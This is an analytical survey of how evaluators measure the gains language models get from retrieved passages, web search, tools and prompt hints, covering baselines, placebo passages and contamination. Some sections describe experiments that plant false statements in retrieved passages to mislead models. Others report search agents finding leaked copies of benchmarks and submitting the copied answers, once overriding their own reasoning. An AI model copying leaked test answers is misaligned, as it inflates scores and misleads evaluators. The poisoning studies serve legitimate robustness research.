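*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a benchmark more demanding without discarding questions. It adds two questions to each original one: one about what the picture shows and one about the knowledge needed to solve the problem. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. On the original MMMU questions, GPT-4o scored 54.85% with images and 46.09% without, a gain of 8.8 points. On the triplets, it scored 25.08% with images and 8.71% without, a gain of 16.4 points. Annotators had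 judged that only about 3% of the MMMU questions could be answered without the image, so most of the 46% came from guessing, partial clues or memory. These rarely produce correct answers to all three linked questions, and blind guessing on three four-option questions succeeds on average only once in 64 tries.

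## Retrieved passages in question answering

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model text to read before it answers. A search program called a retriever finds the few passages in a collection of documents that best match the question and adds them to the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model can then use facts newer than its training data or too obscure for it to have learned.

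To see whether retrieved passages help, evaluators usually ask the same questions closed-book, without the passages. In *CUE-R* (2026), the model Qwen-3 8B answered 58% of 200 questions correctly with retrieved passages and 22% without them, a gain of 36 points. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question draws on two Wikipedia articles. Unlike questions about a missing photograph, most of these still make sense without the passages, and a model can legitimately answer them from memory. The unaided score therefore depends on what the model knows and on whether the prompt lets it use that knowledge.

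### Obscure facts and well-known ones

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a benchmark called PopQA to test when retrieval helps. It has 14,000 questions, with each subject's popularity measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Without retrieval, larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 scored 19%. With one retrieved paragraph per question, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on those questions.

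On popular subjects, however, retrieval could make large models less accurate, because the retrieved text was sometimes misleading and the model could already answer correctly without it. GPT-3's 7-point gain over the whole benchmark is an average of these losses and much larger improvements on other subjects. Mallen's team then retrieved text only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

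*ADAM* (2025), a benchmark of biographical questions, found the same pattern in later models. GPT-4 scored about 65% on little-known people and over 90% on famous ones, and retrieval narrowed such gaps but did not close them. By October 2026, some models gained almost nothing from retrieved evidence, even on specialist material. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested two models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, a branch of fusion research, with and without evidence gathered by two research agents. Gemma 4's score rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one agent's evidence and to 49.4 with the other's. GPT-5.4's score rose from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5, respectively.

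GPT-5.4 scored far below the ceiling, so either the agents did not find what it lacked or its errors had some other cause. The test was also too small to show that GPT-5.4 gained nothing. For Gemma 4, the 95% interval for the difference between the two agents was −3.7 to +5.8 points. If GPT-5.4's scores are about as noisy, a true gain of five points remains possible.

Retrieval does not always help small models. On multiple-choice medical questions, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while models ten times larger stayed within a point or two of their closed-book scores. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that smaller models benefit more, but it measures benefit as a ratio. On one benchmark, a passage containing the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for its smallest models and by 1.9 for its largest. Ratios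 can differ this much even when the gains in points are nearly equal. For example, a model that goes from 20% to 48% multiplies its score by 2.4 and gains 28 points, while one that goes from 30% to 57% multiplies its score by 1.9 and gains 27.

### An instruction that replaced the model's knowledge

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, studied what happens when somebody tampers with retrieved passages. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with three passages per question, and it included these untampered conditions of 147 runs each:

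| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The gain from retrieval was −6.1 points, and with irrelevant passages the model answered no questions correctly, although it could plainly answer most of them without passages. The cause was the prompt. Whenever there were passages, it instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information", and Llama followed this instruction. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, Llama named the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but replied that it did not have enough information when the retrieved passages did not mention the team.

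In the closed-book condition, the model had no context to answer from, so Fasolino told it to use its own knowledge instead. The two conditions therefore differed in both the passages and the instruction, and the −6.1 points are the combined effect. Fasolino acknowledges that the conditions are not strictly matched.

The deficit could also be chance. The 147 runs came from only 37 distinct questions, and with the passages the model missed eight questions that it had answered correctly without them. If it missed those eight every time, they account for at least 24 lost runs. The net loss was only 9 runs, so the passages probably led the model to answer about five other questions correctly. With eight questions lost and five gained out of 37, the paired standard error is almost 10 points.

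Fasolino ran a null test in which two sets of answers to identical prompts had 115 and 114 correct. This rules out a large effect from random word choice, but not from the choice of questions. The test was added because a rounding rule in an earlier version of the study had put one corrupted passage into the supposedly uncorrupted baseline. In that version, the two conditions that should have matched had 115 and 102 correct answers, with 14 disagreements in one direction and 1 in the other.

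The result with irrelevant passages is far too lopsided to be chance, but it makes a poor placebo score. Splitting the gain in the usual way gives

77.6 − 83.7 = (77.6 − 0) + (0 − 83.7).

On this reading, the content of the passages adds 77.6 points to the score, and the mere presence of text lowers it by 83.7. Both effects are mostly due to the instruction. A better design would tell the model in every condition that it may use its own knowledge as well as any passages.

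*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the instruction while keeping the passages the same. A strict version told models to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they looked mistaken, and a soft version let models override them with their own knowledge. When the passages were correct, the choice of instruction hardly mattered. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the average scores of seven commercial models under the two instructions were within 0.1 points of each other.

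Zhou's team then changed one statement in each passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer, and looked at the questions each model had answered correctly closed-book. GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer on 20% of them under the strict instruction and on 8% under the soft one. The average gap across all fifteen systems was 11 to 14 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. An evaluator who tested only with correct passages would have found the same gain for both prompts and missed a large difference in how much the models relied on the passages.

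A model told to be sceptical can still be misled by the passages it is given. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) warned Qwen2.5-14B that the context might be misleading and asked for the true answer. On a set of search-engine questions with a genuine answer passage among distractors, the model's score rose from 37.2% closed-book to 74.2% with the passages, a gain of 37.0 points. On a similar set in which a false answer had replaced the true one in the text, its score fell from 91.5% to 42.0%, a loss of 49.5 points. The model relied heavily on the passages in both cases.

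### Closed-book baselines and refusals

How much a model seems to know depends on how the evaluator asks. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) proposed a system that lets publishers control how AI models search their content, and tested it with gpt-5-mini. They measured the unaided score with two baselines. For the "no-guess" baseline, they used the system's normal prompt with the context left empty. For the "best-guess" baseline, they asked the model to answer from its own knowledge.

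| Benchmark | No-guess | Best-guess | With passages | Gain over no-guess | Gain over best-guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 67% | 86% | 86 | 19 |
| Company filings, single facts | 0% | 0% | 79% | 79 | 79 |
| Company filings, comparisons | 0% | 6% | 63% | 63 | 57 |
| BrowseComp+ (multi-clue web puzzles) | 0% | 0% | 79% | 79 | 79 |

On HotpotQA, retrieval adds either 86 points or 19, depending on the baseline. The larger figure describes the deployed system, which would answer nothing if the retriever returned no passages. The smaller figure measures what the passages add to the model's own knowledge.

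The names of the baselines are a little misleading. The no-guess prompt forbids the model to use its own knowledge at all, rather than just permitting it to abstain. The best-guess prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know, so it doesn't force a guess. gpt-5-mini seems to have taken that option often, judging by its score on the comparison questions. Most of these list up to nine companies and ask which has, say, the highest revenue, so picking a company at random would be right at least 11% of the time, but the model scored 6%. A prompt that demanded an answer would probably raise this baseline, and perhaps the one for HotpotQA too.

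Despite the ban, gpt-5-mini also sometimes used its own knowledge. For 8 of the 100 HotpotQA questions, it gave a correct answer that did not appear in the retrieved text. Chen, Bilal and colleagues conclude that it answered from memory. The 86-point gain attributed to the passages includes those answers.

Chen and Bilal's team counted a refusal as a wrong answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which reports gains of 27 to 42 points from search, excludes refusals and divides correct answers by questions attempted. Excluding refusals can hide most of the effect of retrieval. Suppose a model attempts 20 of 100 questions without retrieved passages and gets 15 right, then attempts 90 with them and gets 63 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions falls from 75% to 70%, although it answers 48 more questions correctly.

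Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately avoids having to choose how to score declined answers. *CLADE* (2026) does this, and uses the closed-book results to correct comparisons between groups of questions. Qwen2.5-7B declined 32% of the questions in one group and 59% in another before reading anything, so the pages could not explain all of the difference in refusals between the groups after reading.

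### Placebo passages

The easiest way to make a placebo passage is to reuse real material from elsewhere. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tests whether search improves when each chunk of text includes the headings it appeared under. Its placebo uses headings from the same depth in other documents, which keeps the format and typical length but makes the content useless. An evaluator of question answering could likewise pair each question with passages retrieved for another question, after checking that they don't contain the answer.

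In *Latent learning* (2025), models trained with retrieval could apply what they had learned in new ways. To test whether this improvement came simply from seeing facts in more varied contexts, the paper used irrelevant documents as the retrieved ones. The improvement on the key tests disappeared, so the content of the documents mattered.

A placebo can also fail by helping too much. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) report that retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 42.3% to 98.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They had a model create the documents by rewriting each test question, its four options and the correct answer as a short reference article. The documents therefore contained the answers, and the 56.3-point gain shows that Llama can find an answer and copy it.

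In another condition, a model replaced the documents' content with filler on the same topic that was meant to be uninformative. Llama should have scored near 42% if the filler had been uninformative, but it scored between 89% and 97%, depending on the version. The filler apparently still contained clues to the answers, so the small drop from 98.6% is weak evidence that models perform well when given useless passages.

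### Questions filtered by closed-book performance

Benchmark designers often remove questions that models can answer without the documents, so that a high score has to come from reading them. Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) did this in *RECON* for a benchmark about long, invented case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. They tested three models on all 1,604 questions without the case files, then dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

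On the remaining questions, the closed-book score was 5.7%, which the paper calls "a downward-biased floor by construction". The score came from the same three models used to filter the questions, so many questions they could answer unaided had already been removed. By definition, the models averaged at least two thirds correct on the 190 dropped questions. Their correct answers to those questions alone would bring their average on the full benchmark to about 8% or more.

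This bias appears even when no question is easier than any other. Imagine three models that each have an independent 20% chance of answering any question correctly. At least two of them will be right on 10.4% of the questions, and the filter removes those. On the rest, each model's score is

(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.104) = 14.3%.

The remaining questions are no harder, and each model would score 20% again on a fresh attempt. B-Clean, the stricter filter for image questions, lowers the unaided score to zero.

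A low unaided score makes the gain look larger than it is. Rerunning the three models used for filtering would do little to correct RECON's figure, because Moharir's team ran every model at temperature 0, where a second attempt mostly repeats the first. A model that took no part in the filtering would give a fairer unaided score. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one such model, and it had the highest accuracy with a case file, 22.4%. Running it closed-book on the 1,414 questions would give a fairer baseline for its own gain.

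Questions about an invented world don't have to be filtered. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses questions about the fictional land of Aventuria. Without retrieval, its two models answered few questions correctly, and their average ratings were close to the bottom of the scale. The correct answers concerned facts that also hold in the real world, such as that mangroves anchor themselves with stilt roots.

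### The gain in log-probability

Accuracy records only whether the answer was right. A passage can make the correct answer much more likely without making it the model's first choice, and the gain in accuracy is then zero. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can measure the change directly:

log p(answer | question, passage) − log p(answer | question).

Here "answer" means the correct answer. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and each bit means that the passage doubled the answer's probability. The table shows four invented questions for a model that always gives its most probable answer.

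| Question | Correct answer, without → with passage | Strongest wrong answer, without → with passage | Result in both conditions | Change in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% → 40% | 60% → 50% | Wrong | +3 |
| 2 | 10% → 20% | 70% → 60% | Wrong | +1 |
| 3 | 48% → 96% | 30% → 2% | Right | +1 |
| 4 | 80% → 40% | 10% → 35% | Right | −1 |

Accuracy is 50% in both conditions, and the four-outcome table would show no questions gained or lost. The log-probability rises by 1 bit on average, and it also shows that the fourth passage nearly turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Accuracy can also change sharply when the log-probability barely moves. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 49% to 51% against a single rival, accuracy on that question jumps from 0 to 1, while the log-probability rises by only 0.06 bits.

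This measure is closely related to V-usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). The standard measure of information, which the previous section applied to images, assumes a reader of unlimited ability. By that measure, encrypting a passage destroys no information, even though no language model could read the result. Xu's team instead asked how much a limited family of predictors, V, can extract. For passages, this gives

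I_V(passage → answer | question) = H_V(answer | question) − H_V(answer | question, passage),

where H_V is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(answer) that any predictor in V can achieve from the inputs listed. An encrypted passage then provides 0 bits if nothing in V can decrypt it.

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022), Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta defined a version of V-usable information for single examples, whose average is the V-usable information. To estimate it, they train one copy of a model with the input and another without it. The log-probability gain from retrieved passages has the same form, but people who evaluate retrieval usually use the same fixed model with and without the passages, and that model may not be the best available predictor in either condition.

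V-usable information is never negative, because the predictor family has to include predictors that ignore the extra input. A fixed model can't always ignore a bad passage, so its average log-probability gain can be negative. A negative average means that the model used the passages badly, but another model, or the same one after training, might still benefit from them.

Closed-book probability, like closed-book accuracy, depends on the prompt. Jin and colleagues compare the log-probabilities of candidate answers to decide whether a model should trust a passage or its memory, and they average the closed-book values over three differently worded prompts. When they used only one prompt, accuracy on questions with misleading passages fell from 73.7% to 54.5%. They also divide each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), because longer answers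 otherwise get lower values.

The wording of the answer key also affects the score. If the key has "New York City" and the model would normally write "NYC", a passage that uses the full name raises the measured probability without adding any information the model lacked. Adding up the probabilities of all accepted wordings before taking the logarithm removes most of this effect.

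## Web search for agents answering hard questions

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses which pages to open, and searches again based on what it finds, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Its gain from search depends on what the web contains and how well the model searches it. The web also contains copies of many benchmarks, so an agent may find the test it is taking, along with the answers.

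### Tool gains on BrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents find answers on the web or mainly use it to check what they already suspect. The paper starts with BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that give several clues about something obscure and ask for its name. One question asks for a learning institution that, among other things, held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

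The researchers ran every question four times, with and without tools, and reported pass@4, which counts a question as solved if at least one of the four answers is right. The average accuracy over the four runs, avg@4, can be much lower. A model with a 10% chance of success on each question has an expected avg@4 of 10% but an expected pass@4 of 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). An unreliable model can therefore have a high pass@4. In Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models had a pass@4 of 100% on families of easy questions, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time.

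The size of the gain also depends on the measure. If tools raise the chance of success from 5% to 20% on every question, the gain is 15 points in avg@4 and about 40 in pass@4. If they raise it from 60% to 80%, the gain is 20 points in avg@4 and about 2 in pass@4.

Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 had a pass@4 of 44.5% on BrowseComp, the highest of the six models tested. Its average accuracy could have been anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 44.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started much lower and gained much more:

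| BrowseComp, pass@4 | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 73.0 | 28.5 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4 | 69.8 | 49.4 | 0.62 |

With tools, the two models scored within about 3 points of each other, with MiniMax ahead. DeepSeek's larger gain comes entirely from its lower unaided score, which depended on the settings. For the closed-book runs, the researchers switched off DeepSeek's extended reasoning, while the GLM and Kimi models could reason at length before answering. DeepSeek could use at most 16,384 tokens for a closed-book answer, and MiniMax 8,192. With tools, each attempt could run to 250 steps and 256,000 tokens, and the tools included a Python interpreter as well as search. Some of the 49.4 points may therefore come from extra reasoning.

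### Search with the supporting documents removed

To see what agents do when search cannot help, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed library of documents. The library's makers labelled the documents that support each answer, as well as "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The researchers removed all the supporting documents, so agents could still search but could only find irrelevant pages and hard negatives.

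| BrowseComp-Plus, pass@4 | Closed-book | Search, support removed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | −36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | −23.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | −13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | −15.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | −13.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | −16.9 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | −19.9 |

Every model did worse with blocked search than with no search. Either column could serve as the "without" condition, and the choice changes the measured contribution of search by 19.9 points on average across the six models and by 36.5 points for MiniMax. If the six models averaged 70% with the full library, for example, the gain would be 43.9 points over the closed-book baseline and 63.8 over the blocked-search baseline. The difference between the two gains is the same for any full-library score, because that score cancels when one gain is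 subtracted from the other.

The closed-book baseline suits someone deciding whether to give a model search. The blocked baseline shows how much an agent already using search depends on finding the right documents. It works like a placebo control, but like some of the placebo passages in the last section, it lowers performance itself.

According to *LiveBrowseComp*, search does harm because agents use it mainly to confirm guesses, and abandon correct ones when they find no confirmation. The prompts are another possible explanation. The closed-book prompt told models to "make your best educated guess" and to commit to any candidate that fitted most of the clues. The default search prompt asked for a rigorous investigation and told models to "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent following that instruction might withhold a correct guess when nothing in the library supported it, much as Llama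 declined to answer in Fasolino's experiment with irrelevant passages.

The Kimi models' scores also fell sharply with a different search prompt, so the exact wording can't be the whole explanation. The hard negatives may also have led agents to wrong answers. Rerunning the blocked condition, once with an instruction to guess and once with only irrelevant documents, would show how much each factor contributed.

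### Where the queries come from

The researchers also checked whether the key information in each search query first appeared in the model's own reasoning (model-originated) or in a search result (retrieval-originated). For every model they examined, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. After a failed search, agents often just reworded the query.

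When a search returned a document that supported the answer, agents seldom seemed to use it. The researchers counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By that measure, the rate of use ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

This is good evidence that agents rely heavily on their own hypotheses, but weaker evidence that they search badly. When a question lists clues about an unnamed institution, a skilled person might also think of candidates and look them up. *LiveBrowseComp* gives no figures on where human searchers' queries come from.

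Search also helps a model check its guesses. Suppose a model gets the right answer in only one of four closed-book attempts. If search lets it recognize that answer and reject the others, it could be right nearly every time. Its avg@4 on that question would rise from 25% towards 100%, while its pass@4 would stay at 100%. The tool gains on BrowseComp are measured with pass@4, so they leave out this benefit.

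### Questions about the last 90 days

To test agents on facts they could not have learned in training, the researchers wrote a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it. They took the facts from continuously updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. Reviewers then discarded any question for which they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones. They also discarded any question that one of three annotators solved within 30 minutes.

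Closed-book accuracy was below 2% for every model, so the gain from search is almost the same as the score with search, and the choice of closed-book prompt hardly matters. The table gives avg@4 with search for 6 of the 11 models.

| With search, avg@4 | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
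| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

Across all 11 models, the drop averaged 28.6 points. The researchers attribute it to the loss of memorized knowledge, because people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. Agents also finished many BrowseComp questions within a few turns, but rarely did so on LiveBrowseComp.

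Memory probably explains part of the drop, but the number of points a model lost doesn't closely follow its closed-book knowledge. MiniMax's closed-book pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus was almost twice GLM 5.1's, yet MiniMax lost slightly fewer points. Another possible cause is the search service that all the agents used, which may cover recent, obscure pages less well than older ones.

*LiveBrowseComp* also argues that rankings on older benchmarks no longer predict performance reliably. BrowseComp scores had a correlation of 0.79 with scores on its Chinese counterpart, but 0.53 with scores on LiveBrowseComp. But with 11 models, the 95% interval around 0.53 runs from about −0.1 to 0.86. The same three models also took the top three places on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

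A benchmark of this kind also becomes less reliable over time, because models trained later may have learned the facts. The questions are also now public on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, so a search agent could find them there.

### Finding the test on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) showed that this already happens with older benchmarks. They define search-time contamination as retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. They ran three search agents made by the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred fields. They also ran the agents on two narrower tests, SimpleQA (short facts) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and gave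 the copied answer.

Their detection method saved the address of every page an agent retrieved and flagged the question if the address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. It misses every copy hosted on other sites. It can also flag unrelated pages, since the string for HLE was "hle", which also occurs in "athlete".

The check flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for each agent, around 1% of SimpleQA questions, and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. On HLE, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han's team reran the agents on them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the overall HLE score (0.034 × 15).

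In the first comparison, agents did no better on flagged GPQA questions than on the others. But blocking Hugging Face in the rerun still lowered the score of Perplexity's Deep Research agent on the flagged questions, an effect the first comparison did not show.

Han and colleagues then varied what the agents could search. Full search roughly tripled the Deep Research agent's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA, compared with no search. Blocking Hugging Face reduced these gains only slightly. Limiting search to pages from before the benchmark's release reduced them more, though scores stayed well above those without search. None of these changes made much difference on GPQA. The date limit removes later copies and discussions of the test wherever they appear, but also new pages that would have been legitimately useful. It also relies on page dates, which some pages lack.

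Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in 2025. Han's team suspected that the agents' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, so the low rate may not last. The usual protections had also failed because other users had uploaded unrestricted copies of access-controlled datasets, and some had removed the marker text that lets developers keep a benchmark out of training data.

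### Leaked answers in medical tests

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks on the whole web. They distinguished three kinds: search results that only point to a benchmark, pages with a question but not its answer, and pages with both. To find the last kind, called explicit leaks, they had a language model judge each page the agent read. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, the judge caught 83% of explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

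The table shows scores for Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks with search off and on. The last column shows the share of questions for which the agent read a page containing both the question and the answer. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Gain | Answer leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.3 | 2.7% |
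| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0 | 94.9 | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| HLE, 149 medical questions | 15.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 | 3.0% |

Each leaked question can add at most one correct answer, so the last column shows the most that the detected leaks could have added to the gain. On MedXpertQA, these leaks account for at most 0.9 of the 12.2 points, so search evidently helped there in some other way, unless the judge missed a great many leaks.

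The result on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, is more doubtful. The agent found leaked answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions. It answered about 95% of those questions correctly, compared with about 85% of the rest. If it would have done equally well on both groups without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to the 14.9-point gain.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, citing the HLE questions. This figure appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a benchmark (20.8%). The same subtraction gives −1.5 points on MedQA and −2.9 on MedMCQA, where the agent scored higher on questions without such results. These comparisons mix the effect of contamination with differences between the questions. Agents may search longer on hard questions,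 which gives them more chances to find a benchmark page. Dropping only the three HLE questions with explicit leaks lowers the score from 24.8% to 23.3%.

The effect of an explicit leak is clearer within a single search. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases on the turn when it found a leaked answer and in 90% one turn later. The 8% figure is somewhat too low because Wang's team counted turns with no answer as wrong.

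Finding a leak doesn't necessarily raise the score, however. Google's Gemini Deep Research read pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaks could have added at most 3 points. The search service Valyu, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

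### How contamination biases the gain

Contamination can make the gain from search too small or too large, depending on how the answers reach the model. Take a test of 100 questions on which a model would score 30 without search and 60 with it if there were no contamination. Suppose the model has memorized the answers to 20 typical questions. It gets those right in both conditions and performs as before on the other 80:

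U = 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44

A = 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68

The gain falls from 30 points to 24. Now suppose the model has memorized nothing, but search leads it to the answers to 20 questions. The unaided score stays at 30, the aided score is again 68, and the gain rises to 38.

| Contamination | Unaided | Aided | Gain | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 20 answers memorized | 44 | 68 | 24 | 0.43 |
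| 20 answers leaked through search | 30 | 68 | 38 | 0.54 |
| 20 memorized, 15 others leaked | 44 | 74 | 30 | 0.54 |

The aided score is 68 in both the second and third rows, so it can't show which kind of contamination occurred. In the last row, both scores are 14 points too high, so the two biases cancel and the raw gain equals the clean value.

In this example, memorizing a share c of the questions multiplies both the gain and the remaining room for improvement by 1 − c, so their ratio, the normalized gain, stays the same. This holds only if the memorized questions would otherwise be as hard as the rest and benefit equally from search. Normalized gain does not correct for leaks through search.

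The best correction for a leak is to rerun the question with the source blocked. Dropping the leaked questions from both conditions also works if they are typical of the test. Marking the leaked answers wrong overcorrects, because the agent would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. In the third row, it would have answered 12 of the 20 leaked questions correctly without the leak, but marking all 20 wrong leaves an aided score of 0.6 × 80 = 48 and a gain of only 18.

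### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Developers often publish two HLE scores for a new model, one with tools and one without. The table gives some from 2026.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 0.13 |
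| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 0.30 |

The figures for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 come from jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The DeepSeek figures come from the developer's own model card, as recorded in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the two conditions for Mythos Preview. Without tools, the model could only reason, while with tools it could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from within its programs. It could also use up to 3 million tokens with tools, with the context condensed every 50,000. The 7.9-point difference is the combined contribution of search, code execution and a very large working budget. LLM Reference lists another run with the same four tools and a cap of 1 million tokens, so two scores "with tools" may come from different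 budgets. To isolate search, an evaluator would need a third condition with the same budget and code execution but no access to the web.

To limit leaks in the condition with tools, Anthropic also blocked sites known to discuss HLE from both the search tool and the page reader. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. Suppose 3% of questions were confirmed leaks, roughly the share that Han's team flagged, and the model would have answered 65% of them correctly without the leak. Marking them all wrong would lower both the score with tools and the gain by about 2 points. The blocklist should keep the true share lower. Neither the blocklist nor the review affects answers that the model memorized in training, which would raise the score without tools.

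DeepSeek's gain is about twice as large as any of the Claude gains. Its lower starting score leaves more room to improve, but its normalized gain is also the highest in the table. The difference could reflect better use of search, more generous tools, weaker protection against leaks, or an unaided run that understated what the model knew. DeepSeek's model card doesn't specify which tools were used.

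Even the set of questions can differ. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that published comparisons often mix scores on the full test with the usually higher scores on its text-only questions. That may be why Wang and colleagues give 44.4% for xAI's Grok 4 Heavy with web access while Han and colleagues give 50.7%. Wang and colleagues also compare the 44.4% with the ordinary Grok 4's 25.4% without search, so both the system and its web access differ. The ordinary Grok 4 scored 38.6% with web access, a gain of 13.2 points.

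## Hints and worked examples in the prompt

A hint is a sentence in the prompt that suggests an answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B." The evaluator chooses whether the hint is correct, so hint experiments can measure how much a model relies on a hint separately from how much the hint helps. Worked examples show the model a few solved problems before the real one. If they raise the score, the gain may come from elicitation, which means drawing out an ability the model already had.

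### Reliance without benefit

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, 30 in each half of the test. The evaluator then adds a hint to every question, correct in the first half and wrong in the second. The model adopts 40% of the hints that contradict its own answer.

In the first half, the model's 20 wrong answers all differ from the hint, and 8 of them become right. In the second half, its 30 right answers all differ from the hint, and 12 of them become wrong. Accuracy falls from 60% to 56%, although at least 20 answers switched to the hinted one. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 20 wrong answers in the second half also differ from the hint. If each question has four options and the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, about 13 would differ, and around 5 of those would switch from one wrong answer to another without changing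 the score.

Let s be the share of contradicting hints that the model adopts and h the share of hints that are right. If the model adopts right and wrong hints equally often, and the hints are equally accurate on the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong, then

gain = s × h × (1 − U) − s × (1 − h) × U = s × (h − U).

For this model, s is 0.4 and U is 0.6:

| Share of hints that are right | 100% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
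| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in points | +16 | 0 | −4 | −24 |

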